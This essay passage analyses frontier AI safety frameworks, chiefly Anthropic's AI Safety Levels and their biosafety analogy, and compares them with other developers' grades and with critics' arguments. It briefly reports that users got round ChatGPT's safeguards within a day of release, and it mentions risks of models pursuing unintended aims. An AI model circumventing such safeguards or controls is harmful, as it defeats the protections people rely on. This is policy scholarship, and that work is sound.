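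Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind uses the term "Critical Capability Level" for a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework covers the risks that people could misuse a model for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, that a model could speed up AI research dangerously, and that it could pursue aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds, which serve much the same purpose as the safety margin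 in Anthropic's first policy.

Four of the twelve frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared in February 2026 show how widely the grades differ. G42 is an AI company based in Abu Dhabi.

| Developer | Grades | What each grade requires |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Moderate, High, Critical | Moderate: release with suitable safeguards. High: no release. Critical: stop development |
| Microsoft | Low, Medium, High, Critical | Low and Medium: release under the company's usual rules. High and Critical: further review and safeguards |
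| NVIDIA | MR1 to MR5 (MR stands for model risk) | Engineers document the results at the lower grades. A business unit leader must approve the risk assessment at MR4, and an independent committee at MR5 |
| G42 | Levels 1 to 4 | Basic safeguards at level 1, rising to the strongest security measures at level 4 |

Companies that use the same level name can commit to different actions. If a new model is rated High for cybersecurity, Meta must withhold it, while OpenAI may release it with safeguards. At Critical, Meta promises to stop development, while Microsoft requires the same further review as at High. Companies also set different criteria for the levels. Meta, for example, reserves Critical for a model that would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios in its framework.

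Developers also use numbers differently. NVIDIA's mostly determine who has to approve a model, although its example of an "independent committee" is its own AI ethics committee. G42's scheme looks the most like the biosafety levels, because its four numbered sets of safeguards, which it simply calls levels, get stricter from one to four. Level 2 includes real-time monitoring and filters on users' requests, and level 3 adds encryption and phased release.

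If any developer's vocabulary spread, it was more likely OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Six of the twelve developers use "critical" in the name of a grade or threshold: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. The other five may not have copied OpenAI, because "high" and "critical" were common terms in corporate risk management long before 2023.

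Some frameworks have no graded levels. Amazon sets thresholds that a model either crosses or does not, and xAI and Magic tie theirs to scores on standard tests. Like Anthropic, these companies make if-then commitments.

### The pledge at Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries signed voluntary commitments to publish frontier safety frameworks for their most capable models. Each company named its own levels. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list seven titles for these documents, including "frontier AI framework" and "AI risk management framework", and say there are others.

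The number of companies with a safety framework grew quickly after the Seoul summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 in a November 2025 interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*, and found that the number had more than doubled during the year. The Seoul pledge cannot explain the first frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before the summit, but it may well explain many of the later ones.

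Bengio and colleagues found that most of the frameworks include tests for dangerous abilities, capability thresholds, protection against theft of the weights, and responses ranging from restricting access to pausing development. Many of these measures are voluntary. The update also cites a study which found that AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, one of Anthropic's main promises for ASL-3.

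### Researchers who used the levels as a scale

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) made the earliest scholarly request to standardise the levels, 24 days after Anthropic published them. The paper, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was about defence in depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that a single failure does not cause a disaster.

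They looked first at nuclear power, the industry most closely associated with the idea, and decided against copying it. Reactors come in a few well-understood designs, and their accidents tend to follow a standard course, whereas AI systems can fail in many ways. Cybersecurity seemed a better guide because its systems change quickly and its attackers adapt.

Ee and colleagues also wanted safeguards in proportion to risk, so they needed tiers. They summarised Anthropic's four levels, noted that the biosafety levels had inspired them, and urged developers and policymakers to agree on "the levels of the ASL system, or an equivalent tiered system" and on what developers must do at each level. They did not ask whether the biosafety comparison holds, although they had just examined the nuclear one closely. The biosafety name may have reassured them, but the words "or an equivalent" suggest that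 they cared mainly about having tiers. The request is also missing from their seven formal recommendations, which cover matters such as a catalogue of security measures.

The agreement they wanted had not come about by 2026, when Bengio and colleagues found that developers still differed on how to define their tiers and thresholds and how often to test.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) rely on the levels more heavily in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that developers of powerful AI should supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, much as engineers must for aircraft. The guarantee would need three parts. A world model would describe mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification would define which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof, that others could check, that the system meets the specification within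 that model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argued that ordinary testing cannot provide such a guarantee, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. To say when stronger guarantees become necessary, Dalrymple and colleagues adopted Anthropic's scale of danger for the whole paper, and argued that the need would become increasingly critical "with ASL-3 and beyond".

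For Anthropic, a level was primarily a set of safety measures, but Dalrymple and colleagues used the levels to classify AI systems by capability. They also wrote that ASL-4 and above generally refer to human-level and superhuman intelligence, a firmer claim than Anthropic's own guesses.

In a footnote, they describe the ASL framework as a type of Safety Integrity Level, a grade used in safety standards for industrial equipment and cars, and also mention its biosafety model. The comparison with industrial standards makes the ASLs look more rigorous than they are. In IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, each higher level cuts the tolerable rate of dangerous failure by a factor of ten. Anthropic set no failure rate for any of its levels, and Bengio and colleagues found that developers' frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk. The biosafety levels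 don't have measured failure rates either, so they are the fairer comparison on this point.

Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the Future of Life Institute's table as a similar scheme, though it borrowed from Anthropic's. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, is the institute's president.

OpenAI's four grades already existed when this paper appeared, so its authors could have used those instead of Anthropic's levels. They may have found the biosafety association helpful, but numbers are also convenient in a technical argument. "ASL-3 and beyond" would have been just as compact if Anthropic had numbered its levels without mentioning laboratories.

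*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, lists how developers classify the danger that models might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It places Anthropic's ASL-3 and ASL-4 next to OpenAI's High and Critical and Google's Critical Capability Level, as different names for much the same concern.

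### Frameworks with and without the biosafety name

There is little sign that frameworks without biosafety names had a harder time with governments and experts, as they should have if the name was a major reason for acceptance. The Seoul commitments covered all 16 companies, whatever they called their levels, and later legal rules refer to safety frameworks without requiring a biosafety comparison.

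In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because, after their own tests, they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. They described much the same finding in three different vocabularies, and only Anthropic's came from biosafety. In their November update, Bengio and colleagues reported the three decisions together and did not treat Anthropic's as better founded. In the 2026 report, the ASLs are one entry in a column headed "Risk tiers or equivalent and associated safeguards".

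The press could explain plain grades too. Help Net Security explained OpenAI's term Critical in one sentence with no analogy, though many of its readers work in computer security and would have needed less help than most. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported this without mentioning biosafety. The requirement is still only a proposal, but it shows a company using the conditional promise by itself to ask for common rules.

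This evidence favours the if-then form over the name, and also over the tiers, since Amazon, xAI and Magic joined the same group of recognised frameworks without using tiers. But the test has serious weaknesses, most obviously that nobody measured acceptance. A signature at a summit or a row in an expert report shows that a framework was not turned away, but not how much anyone trusted it.

The contributors to the International AI Safety Report may also have been the wrong audience for a borrowed name, since they know the field well and can judge a capability threshold without help. The name should matter most to people who can't, such as a minister with ten minutes to read a briefing, and the comparison of frameworks contains almost nothing about them.

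Anthropic also published first, and its analogy may have helped officials get used to AI companies publishing graded precautions. Later companies could have benefited without repeating the analogy, which would fit the pattern in sustainability reporting. However, OpenAI published its framework only three months later, which left officials little time to adjust. OpenAI was also already the best-known company in the field, and its fame may have given its framework the legitimacy that the biosafety name gave Anthropic's.

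The frameworks also differ in quality. In a study from the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. The scores measure what the companies put in writing, and the researchers warn that practice may differ. Still, if officials did respect Anthropic's policy more than the others, they may have been responding to its contents. Only one framework carries the biosafety name, so the effect of the name can't be separated from everything else that is distinctive about Anthropic.

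### Imitation under uncertainty

The frameworks may also have spread for a reason largely unrelated to how persuasive they were. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, and identified three pressures. Organisations yield to coercive pressure from governments and others they depend on. They absorb the norms of the professionals they employ. And when they are uncertain about their goals or do not understand their technology well, they copy organisations that seem more legitimate or successful, even without evidence that the copied practice works. DiMaggio and Powell cite Japan, which in the late nineteenth century sent officials abroad to study institutions such as the French courts and the British navy, and modelled its own on them.

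In 2023, frontier AI developers could not reliably predict what their next models would be able to do, which gave them good reason to borrow the structure of a policy that a respected rival had already published. They could also draw on professional guidance from METR, which had set out what a responsible scaling policy should contain. The Seoul pledge added mild pressure from governments, although the companies signed it voluntarily.

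Most companies waited until 2025, after the pledge, to publish their policies. If uncertainty alone had driven the copying, more would probably have published soon after Anthropic and OpenAI did, so government pressure probably mattered more for the later companies than a wish to resemble the leaders. Models also became more dangerous in 2025, which would have given cautious companies their own reason to write a policy.

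DiMaggio and Powell's account weakens any inference from the number of frameworks to their merit, because imitation and pressure could have produced twelve frameworks even if nobody outside the companies had judged any of them adequate. It doesn't explain why the developers copied the structure but not the name. Commercial rivalry is a simpler explanation for that. A competitor that graded its models by AI Safety Level would have advertised Anthropic's policy and invited comparison on Anthropic's terms. The name spread among think tanks and academics, who had no such worry.

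## The criticism that the biosafety comparison lends unearned credibility

The think tanks and academics who took up the AI Safety Levels seldom asked whether AI models resemble pathogens in the ways that matter. Several other readers who did ask concluded that Anthropic was relying on a reputation that others had built in biosafety.

In a comment on *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, a LessWrong review of the policy's first version, someone with experience of BSL-3 laboratories called the biosafety levels a good metaphor. Their main objection was that Anthropic's commitments were voluntary and could give policymakers "a way to make it look like they've done something". Someone else could think that the promises are serious but the comparison misleads people. Critics of the biosafety comparison and critics of voluntary frameworks therefore need different answers, even when both warn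 of false reassurance.

### Critics of the comparison

Vaniver, who disclosed having friends at Anthropic and a financial interest in OpenAI, considered ASL-3 and above necessarily speculative because Anthropic had to describe them without an example. Anthropic could point to its current models for ASL-2, whereas the people who drew up the biosafety levels could list known pathogens for each tier.

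This matters most when a developer does not yet know what a new model can do. Anthropic treated such a model as ASL-2 until testing showed warning signs. Vaniver thought presuming ASL-3 would be more secure, because the developer might discover the danger too late to protect the model. Suddenly stopping training might also alert thieves that a company with weak security had something worth stealing.

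When data on a biological agent are insufficient, the biosafety manual's editors advise stricter safeguards than may prove necessary, according to *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its writer claims no expertise in biosafety.

One commenter replied that Anthropic's safety margin already addressed the problem, since its tests should give a warning well before a model becomes dangerous. Vaniver answered with a case that the margin does not settle. If Anthropic's researchers see a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase in computation will trigger the ASL-3 warning, they can build ASL-3 security early, at some cost, or go ahead at ASL-2. Vaniver found it unclear which they would or should do. A laboratory manager who saw a 10% chance that a sample contained a lethal airborne microbe would presumably open it at BSL-3.

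The history of recombinant DNA offers a better reply to the charge of speculation. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists graded experiments that nobody had yet done, and the NIH's P1 to P4 levels grew out of those guesses. Vaniver's contrast therefore holds for known germs but not for spliced organisms. However, the biologists started with strict rules and relaxed them later, whereas Anthropic planned to start with light rules and tighten them when test results required it. A wrong guess by the biologists wasted time and money, but one by Anthropic could leave a dangerous model badly protected.

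Anthropic had itself called its ideas about ASL-4 and beyond "so speculative that they are likely to bear little resemblance to the final version". Vaniver did not accuse it of hiding any of this, and praised the policy for reading like work in progress. Vaniver worried more that Anthropic might manage the step from ASL-2 to ASL-3 well, giving everyone the mistaken impression that the system worked, and then fail at the step to ASL-4.

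Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University made a more academic version of the objection in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, published on 30 September 2024. Kasirzadeh treated Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so Anthropic infers it from things it can observe, such as test results, and expresses it as a grade. The instrument is valid if the grade reflects the real risk, and reliable if different evaluators would give the same model the same grade.

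One of her six challenges is that the biosafety scale stops at 4, while the ASLs had no top. She argued that undefined upper levels could make the safety standard a moving target and encourage complacency, because developers could put off the hardest safeguards to some unspecified later date. An open-ended scale might also create a "false sense of safety" by implying that safeguards can keep growing alongside capabilities indefinitely.

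Anthropic deliberately left the scale open, writing that definitions of all the future levels "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It also promised to pause if safeguards fell behind, which implies that they might. Anyone who had read the policy would know that the scale carried no guarantee, but someone who knew only the numbers might not.

BSL-4, the top of the biosafety scale, is already so strict that little could be added short of forbidding the work. Even so, the limit is not entirely fixed. According to Vaniver, samples from space count as BSL-4 by default, but to a stricter standard than any existing BSL-4 laboratory could meet. Still, BSL-4 laboratories exist and people work in them, whereas in 2023 nobody knew what an ASL-4 safeguard would be. Kasirzadeh's objection therefore holds in a narrower form, because a number in a familiar sequence can lead readers to assume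 that somebody already knows how to build what it stands for.

David Manheim compared the dangers themselves rather than the safety levels. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, written when the EU's AI Act was still new, he argued that pathogens have a well-defined target, the human body, which changes little and is studied intensively by medicine. AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, politics or the economy, and few of these have been shown to be robust. Doctors and laboratories also know which diseases to report and to whom, while AI developers had no body to report worrying incidents to.

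If Manheim is right about the target, the comparison fits only part of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic distinguished containment risks, which come from merely possessing a powerful model, from deployment risks, which come from people using it. Its containment measures, such as guarding the weights against theft, resemble a laboratory's locked doors and filters. Its deployment measures have no counterpart in the biosafety levels, because Anthropic sells access to its models and has to block the dangerous uses while allowing all the others, whereas a BSL-3 laboratory does not sell access to its microbes.

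A commenter called Steve objected that no analogy is good or bad in general. He said that he and Manheim are very alike when it comes to their hearts and probably quite different when it comes to films, so it makes no sense to ask whether their similarities outweigh their differences. Manheim agreed that a careful reasoner could keep the similarities and differences apart, but said that people were not doing so in practice. He wanted those who explain AI risk to the public to give up "rhetorical shortcuts that imply wrong and misleading things". In the post, he had accepted that similar strategies can sometimes work in both fields once people understand the limits.

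Given this concession, Manheim's objection depends on how carefully someone draws the comparison. Anthropic's policy acknowledged that its higher levels described systems nobody had yet built, a difference that Amodei left out at Bletchley. But the policy did not mention the differences that Manheim raises, such as AI's much wider range of targets, so his objection applies to both the policy and the speech.

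### Critics of voluntary frameworks

Simeon Campos, who posts as simeon_c, criticised how responsible scaling policies manage risk, not their comparison with biosafety. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, posted on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, simeon_c (2023) compared the policies with standard risk management. In most dangerous industries, he wrote, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, in both likelihood and severity, and then shows that its activities stay below that amount. He argued that responsible scaling policies instead start from signs of danger, such as a model's ability to help with a weapon, without specifying how much risk those signs represent.

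Campos's example was Anthropic's statement that an ASL-3 model would be "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. "Unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, which are very different risks, and Campos doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below one in a thousand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to keep serious core damage below one event in 10,000 years of operation. For 100 reactors, this works out at one event a century, and citizens can argue about whether that is too many, which they can't do with "unlikely".

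Campos also objected to a name, in his case "responsible scaling", which he thought would mislead policymakers. He suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. The forecasters and AI safety researchers he had asked put the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction at several percent, with some going as high as 5%. These estimates are weak evidence because they came from an informal poll of acquaintances about systems that did not yet exist. Later experience is also very weak evidence against them, because even at a yearly risk of 5%, the world would have a 95% chance of getting through any given year.

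Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied the next day. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but thought the real question was whether putting such policies into law would make stronger laws easier or harder to pass later. He expected it to make them easier, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new occasions to act. Campos thought there was too little time for that and expected companies to push for the weak version.

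In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an advocate who had been refining the idea took a position close to Hubinger's, arguing that voluntary policies could reduce risk by creating urgency around protective measures but were no substitute for regulation. If this is right, a policy can be inadequate and still useful, and critics have to show that it delayed something better.

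In *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (23 November 2023), AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argued more broadly that world leaders had lent their legitimacy to methods that technology companies developed in-house. The piece quotes Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology and calls these methods a "safety veneer" with little connection to safety engineering. In AlgoSoc's view, software becomes unsafe when it grows too complex for anyone to vouch for, and frontier models have this problem by design.

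AlgoSoc did not expect certification to help and cited the Peanut Corporation of America as an example. When the company's peanuts tested positive for salmonella, its chief executive, Stewart Parnell, ordered staff to retest them until the result was negative. The outbreak killed nine people, and a court sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison. AlgoSoc said AI companies might retest their models in the same way.

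Anthropic's rule for scoring autonomy makes an honest version of this mistake less likely. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds one time in five would fail the task only about one time in nine. An executive who wanted the model to fail could still repeat the whole test until it did, which would take about nine runs on average, and nobody outside the company would know. The peanut case therefore supports giving outside inspectors access to every result more than it supports abandoning certification.

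The essay is less convincing where it denies that the risks of complex models are related to their capabilities. The findings about biological weapons that led three developers to strengthen their safeguards in 2025 are evidence against this. AlgoSoc would presumably distrust the companies' own tests, but a company that wanted only to reassure people had little reason to publish such a finding.

In April 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published a more technical version of the charge. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accused AI developers of "safety revisionism", or taking over the terms of safety engineering and changing their meaning.

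Khlaaf and Myers West's clearest example is the safety case. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. Regulators often require one before approval. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind uses the term for something that sets a robustness target, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target someone else has already justified. They worry that officials who know the engineering meaning will assume that a developer complies with established standards, and will approve systems that have only "a veneer of safety".

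This criticism applies less to the ASLs than to safety cases. Anthropic coined a new term and said what had inspired it, so a laboratory inspector would not mistake ASL-3 for BSL-3. "Safety case" is an old term with altered contents, so a defence official might well take a developer's safety case for the traditional kind.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger point about who decides which risks are acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr held that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and society should decide which to accept. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic described a commitment to "keep risks below acceptable levels", and Anthropic itself decided what was acceptable. The biosafety precedent does little to justify this, because the scientists at Asilomar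 also decided among themselves which risks to accept, and Senator Kennedy complained that they had.

### Whether the levels were established

The critics share a fear that comparing the ASLs with biosafety levels may lead people to believe the new scheme is established, inspected by outsiders and supported by evidence. Anthropic claimed none of these things outright, so each needs checking against what was true of both systems.

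The biosafety levels were well established by 2023. At a National Academies workshop, one participant said the manual had been the basis for guidelines, and even regulations, in other countries.

Anthropic's levels had no history when they were published. A single company had written them, with advice from ARC Evals, and no other developer had tried them. Anthropic expected to revise them often, and by July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Frequent revision can be a sign that a company is learning, but it also means the levels are not yet established.

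The policy would not have misled a careful reader, because it made clear how unfinished the levels were. But the Bletchley speech could have misled an official who heard nothing else, because Amodei introduced his levels in the same sentence as the "internationally recognized" biosafety system. Anthropic's levels resembled the biosafety levels of 1976 more than those of 2023, but a senator who heard about P3 laboratories in 1976 knew that the scale was new.

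### Whether outsiders inspected them

Oversight of biosafety levels depends on the laboratory, and a private one that uses neither select agents nor federal money may escape it. Some experienced people in the field do not want much more oversight. In the American Society for Microbiology's *Nearer the Bench Than the Beltway*, Franz, who co-wrote a commentary on the subject, argued that many advocates of more regulation had never run a high-containment laboratory. He thought that good training, openness and ethics can reduce accidents, and that regulating such laboratories like nuclear ones would not work because the materials are so different.

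In 2023 no outsider inspected the ASLs. The experts Anthropic planned to have test its ASL-3 models would work as the company's own testers, with no duty to report to a regulator. Kasirzadeh was most worried about false negatives, in which a developer gives a dangerous model too low a level. A developer can make this mistake in good faith by considering too few threats, or by testing each model on its own when the danger comes from several systems working together. She proposed tying developers' financial obligations to the accuracy of their classifications and having diverse panels refine the criteria over time.

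The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which had published the 2023 call to standardise the levels, also wanted more outside checks. Its *Responsible Scaling* compared Anthropic's policy with the British government's guidance. It called for external scrutiny of whether the evaluation methods work, and for verifiable risk thresholds, with separate ones for biological and cyber misuse. IAPS also noted that Anthropic mentioned communicating with governments only in the emergency clause about a reckless rival, and suggested that the company should at least tell the relevant agencies when a model reached a given threshold, such as ASL-3.

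The comparison was quite likely to mislead people about inspection. A minister who assumes that somebody inspects a BSL-3 laboratory will probably assume that somebody checks an ASL-3 classification too. The minister would be wrong about Anthropic and partly wrong about laboratories. Given the GAO's findings, "modeled loosely after" the biosafety levels describes Anthropic's arrangements rather well, since both systems depended heavily on self-policing.

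Self-policing is also riskier in AI than in biology. Manheim points out that researchers generally accept biosafety protocols because they protect the researchers themselves. A technician who skips a step in a BSL-3 lab may be the first to fall ill, whereas an AI developer who underrates a model's danger puts strangers at risk and may profit from the earlier release.

Anthropic has since moved some way towards its critics. The July 2026 version of its policy has a section on external review that describes how it selects reviewers, when they work and what access they have. This came nearly three years after the comparison, so it cannot justify what people believed in 2023.

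### Whether evidence supported them

The evidence behind biosafety levels is uneven. Scientists know a good deal about how particular germs spread and how often they kill, and they can test whether a filter works. The manual's contributors have also assessed individual agents and recommended a level for each. But there is no measured estimate of how many infections each step up the scale prevents.

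Some biosafety specialists regard this as a weakness of their field. In *Biosafety Needs to Redefine Itself as a Science*, written five months before Anthropic published its policy, Schwartz et al. (2023) argued that the field needs a habit of continuous experimentation. They compared it with nursing, which moved from rote procedures to a mission advanced through empirical research. They also complained that biosafety lacks the recognition as a field of inquiry that helps other disciplines win research money. Manheim, by contrast, credits decades of effort with greatly reducing laboratory accidents, though the gaps the GAO found make this hard to check.

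Anthropic had less evidence to rely on. It wrote in the policy that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today", and it called its tests for misuse "fundamentally difficult". Kasirzadeh attributed part of the difficulty to the limits of expert attacks on a model, which depend on the attackers' imagination and can't cover every possible request. Once the model is on sale, customers will also use it in ways that the testers did not. She also questioned the policy's definition of catastrophe, because Anthropic gave no argument for setting the threshold at thousands of deaths rather than 10,000 or 100,000.

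One of Manheim's commenters doubted that immunology should be called well understood, since immunologists usually answer practical questions with "it depends". Manheim replied that immunologists at least have trusted methods for finding an answer, even if those methods are slow and expensive. He said AI developers cannot verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment does little to rule out later misuse. The two systems differ in evidence because a biosafety level combines fairly good knowledge of the hazard with expert judgement about the precautions, while in 2023 an ASL rested on judgement for both.

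Scarce data do not fully excuse the absence of numbers. Campos noted that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also faced rare and poorly understood accidents but developed methods for estimating their probabilities. In the Safety Integrity Levels used for industrial equipment, each level corresponds to a range of failure rates. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, a safety function at level 3 fails between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times it is needed. An engineer who knows that scale could expect far too much from ASL-3 or BSL-3.

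A general reader who took the numbers as measurements would be misled about both systems, especially Anthropic's. This mistake is less worrying than the one about inspection, because Anthropic admitted the weakness of its evidence more plainly than most companies would.

### The replies

Anthropic's defenders can point to the word "loosely", which the company used in the policy, at Bletchley, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the British government. This consistency suggests that Anthropic did not want people to take the resemblance literally. But a listener can't tell from the word which parts of the comparison fail, and could reasonably guess that the scheme leaves out biosafety's rooms and air filters but keeps its inspectors.

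The biosafety levels began as advice from practitioners. At the National Academies workshop, one speaker said the manual was advisory because the NIH and CDC had no regulatory authority. Another saw no problem with institutions and agencies using its general recommendations to write their own stricter guidance. Anthropic could hope that its framework will likewise become a basis for rules that others write.

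The NIH and CDC run laboratories, so they too write guidance for themselves, but they do not sell pathogens, whereas Anthropic sells the models that its levels govern. The NIH could also make its recombinant DNA rules a condition of its grants, while Anthropic could not compel a rival to do anything. Even if both are voluntary, advice from a public body that funds the research and advice from a company about its own products do not deserve the same trust.

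A familiar name can also attract scrutiny. Vaniver asked what the tiers contain and Kasirzadeh asked where the scale stops, because both knew how the biosafety levels handle these questions. Critics have less to compare a grade such as High with. The analogy also helped people think about a footnote in which Anthropic said a model could move from ASL-3 down to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. Vaniver accepted the rule about defences, likening it to moving a pathogen from BSL-4 to BSL-3 once a treatment exists. The rule about information looked worse, because a company could benefit if the dangerous information came out elsewhere.

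These questions came from people with the time to read a long policy and write about it. People who don't read the policy are the most likely to rely on the name, and a critical post on LessWrong would rarely reach them. So the name may have brought Anthropic more trust and more scrutiny, from different audiences.

The strongest defence is that Anthropic kept its ASL-3 promise by putting those safeguards into use in May 2025. This is some of the evidence Campos had asked for that companies would raise their ambitions over a few years, and it supports a good deal of retrospective credit for that level. However, Vaniver had foreseen this kind of early success and warned that people would read too much into it. Good ASL-3 safeguards show little about whether anyone can build adequate ones for far more capable models.

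### What would show that the credibility was unearned

The criticism needs evidence both that the name made people trust the policy more and that they then trusted it more than it deserved.

An experiment could test the first part. Researchers would give officials the same policy in two versions, one with the biosafety comparison and one with plain grades, and ask how much they trusted it. They should also ask whether the officials thought an outside body checked the levels, and whether they still saw a need for legislation. The critics would have a weaker case if the comparison raised trust without creating false beliefs, such as the belief that inspectors check the levels.

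Campos proposed a usable test in 2023. An independent body would choose a panel of risk managers, AI experts and forecasters with no conflicts of interest. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that a state such as Russia or North Korea steals an ASL-3 model, the chance that a stolen model then helps cause a catastrophe, and the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse. It would publish its method and most of its results.

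Suppose, for illustration, that the panel estimated a 5% chance of theft each year and a 1% chance that a theft would lead to catastrophe. That would mean an average of one catastrophe every 2,000 years from theft alone, five times the frequency that American regulators allow for serious core damage in a reactor. A catastrophe as Anthropic defines it would probably also kill far more people than most core damage would. It would then be hard to say that ASL-3 had earned the reputation of a mature safety system. If the estimated risk were a thousand times lower, Anthropic's levels would deserve more credit than most of their critics give them.

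An outside evaluator might also find that a developer had classified a model with ASL-3 capabilities as ASL-2. One such case might be an accident, but several would show that the grades were unreliable in the way Kasirzadeh feared.

The records of ministers and legislators could provide evidence for or against the criticism. If a minister heard the comparison and asked who inspects the levels, that would be evidence that a familiar name invites scrutiny. If the minister's staff wrote in a briefing that AI companies already had a system like the one for laboratories, and that new rules could wait, that would be the critics' best evidence.

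## The first use of level 3 in May 2025 and what readers took from it

Anthropic first used level 3 in May 2025, and reporters had to explain it to people who would never read the policy. Their articles show what a general reader could have learned about the levels. The meaning of "ASL" had changed somewhat since Bletchley.

### What Anthropic changed in October 2024

Version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 15 October 2024. In the changelog, Anthropic noted that "ASL" now refers to groups of safeguards, and that "it previously also referred to models". Under the old usage, Anthropic used one number for both how dangerous a model was and how well it was protected. The new policy separates these into capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make the existing protections inadequate, and ASL Standards, which are sets of protections.

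Each standard has a deployment part, which covers misuse by people who can use the model, and a security part, which covers theft of the weights. Some dangers require only one part. For example, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic but was no help with weapons, Anthropic would have to apply at least ASL-3 security, because a thief could use the model to speed up AI development. It would not necessarily have to apply the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, so the model would have no single level.

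The weapons threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic compares what such people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have money and up to a year. Vaniver worried that models could move down a level after dangerous information leaked elsewhere. The fixed date addresses this because information leaked later is not part of the comparison.

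Anthropic also decided that the modest autonomy it had worried about in 2023 did not by itself justify ASL-3. A model that can do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours now reaches a "checkpoint", which prompts further tests and faster preparation. This change brought the policy closer to Amodei's simplified account at Bletchley, in which a model reached level 3 by becoming useful for catastrophic misuse.

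The revision made the ASLs more like biosafety levels in two ways. An ASL now applied to safeguards rather than to a model, much as a biosafety level applies to laboratory work rather than to a microbe. Anthropic also moved towards the biosafety manual's caution about missing data. From October 2024, it would act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

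The body of the new policy never mentions biosafety, but Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a post for a wider audience, introduces the standards as "Inspired by Biosafety Levels". In the same sentence, Anthropic wrote that the levels begin "at ASL-1 for models that have very basic capabilities", using the old meaning while announcing the new one. A day later, Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks* presented ASL-1 as the lowest-risk level.

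Outside checks on Anthropic increased slightly. It promised to commission a third-party review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether it had followed its own procedures. It also promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, much as IAPS had suggested. Anthropic's own review of the first year found small lapses, such as a set of tests finished three days late.

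### The launch of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic nearly had to use ASL-3 in February 2025. According to a profile of Amodei in Bloomberg Businessweek, senior safety staff warned him days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might help people make biological weapons. The testers offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

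The model had still done somewhat better than earlier ones on tests that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to protect its next top model at ASL-3 even if it had not yet established a need. Anthropic wanted the safeguards in place before they were necessary and expected to have to improve them in use.

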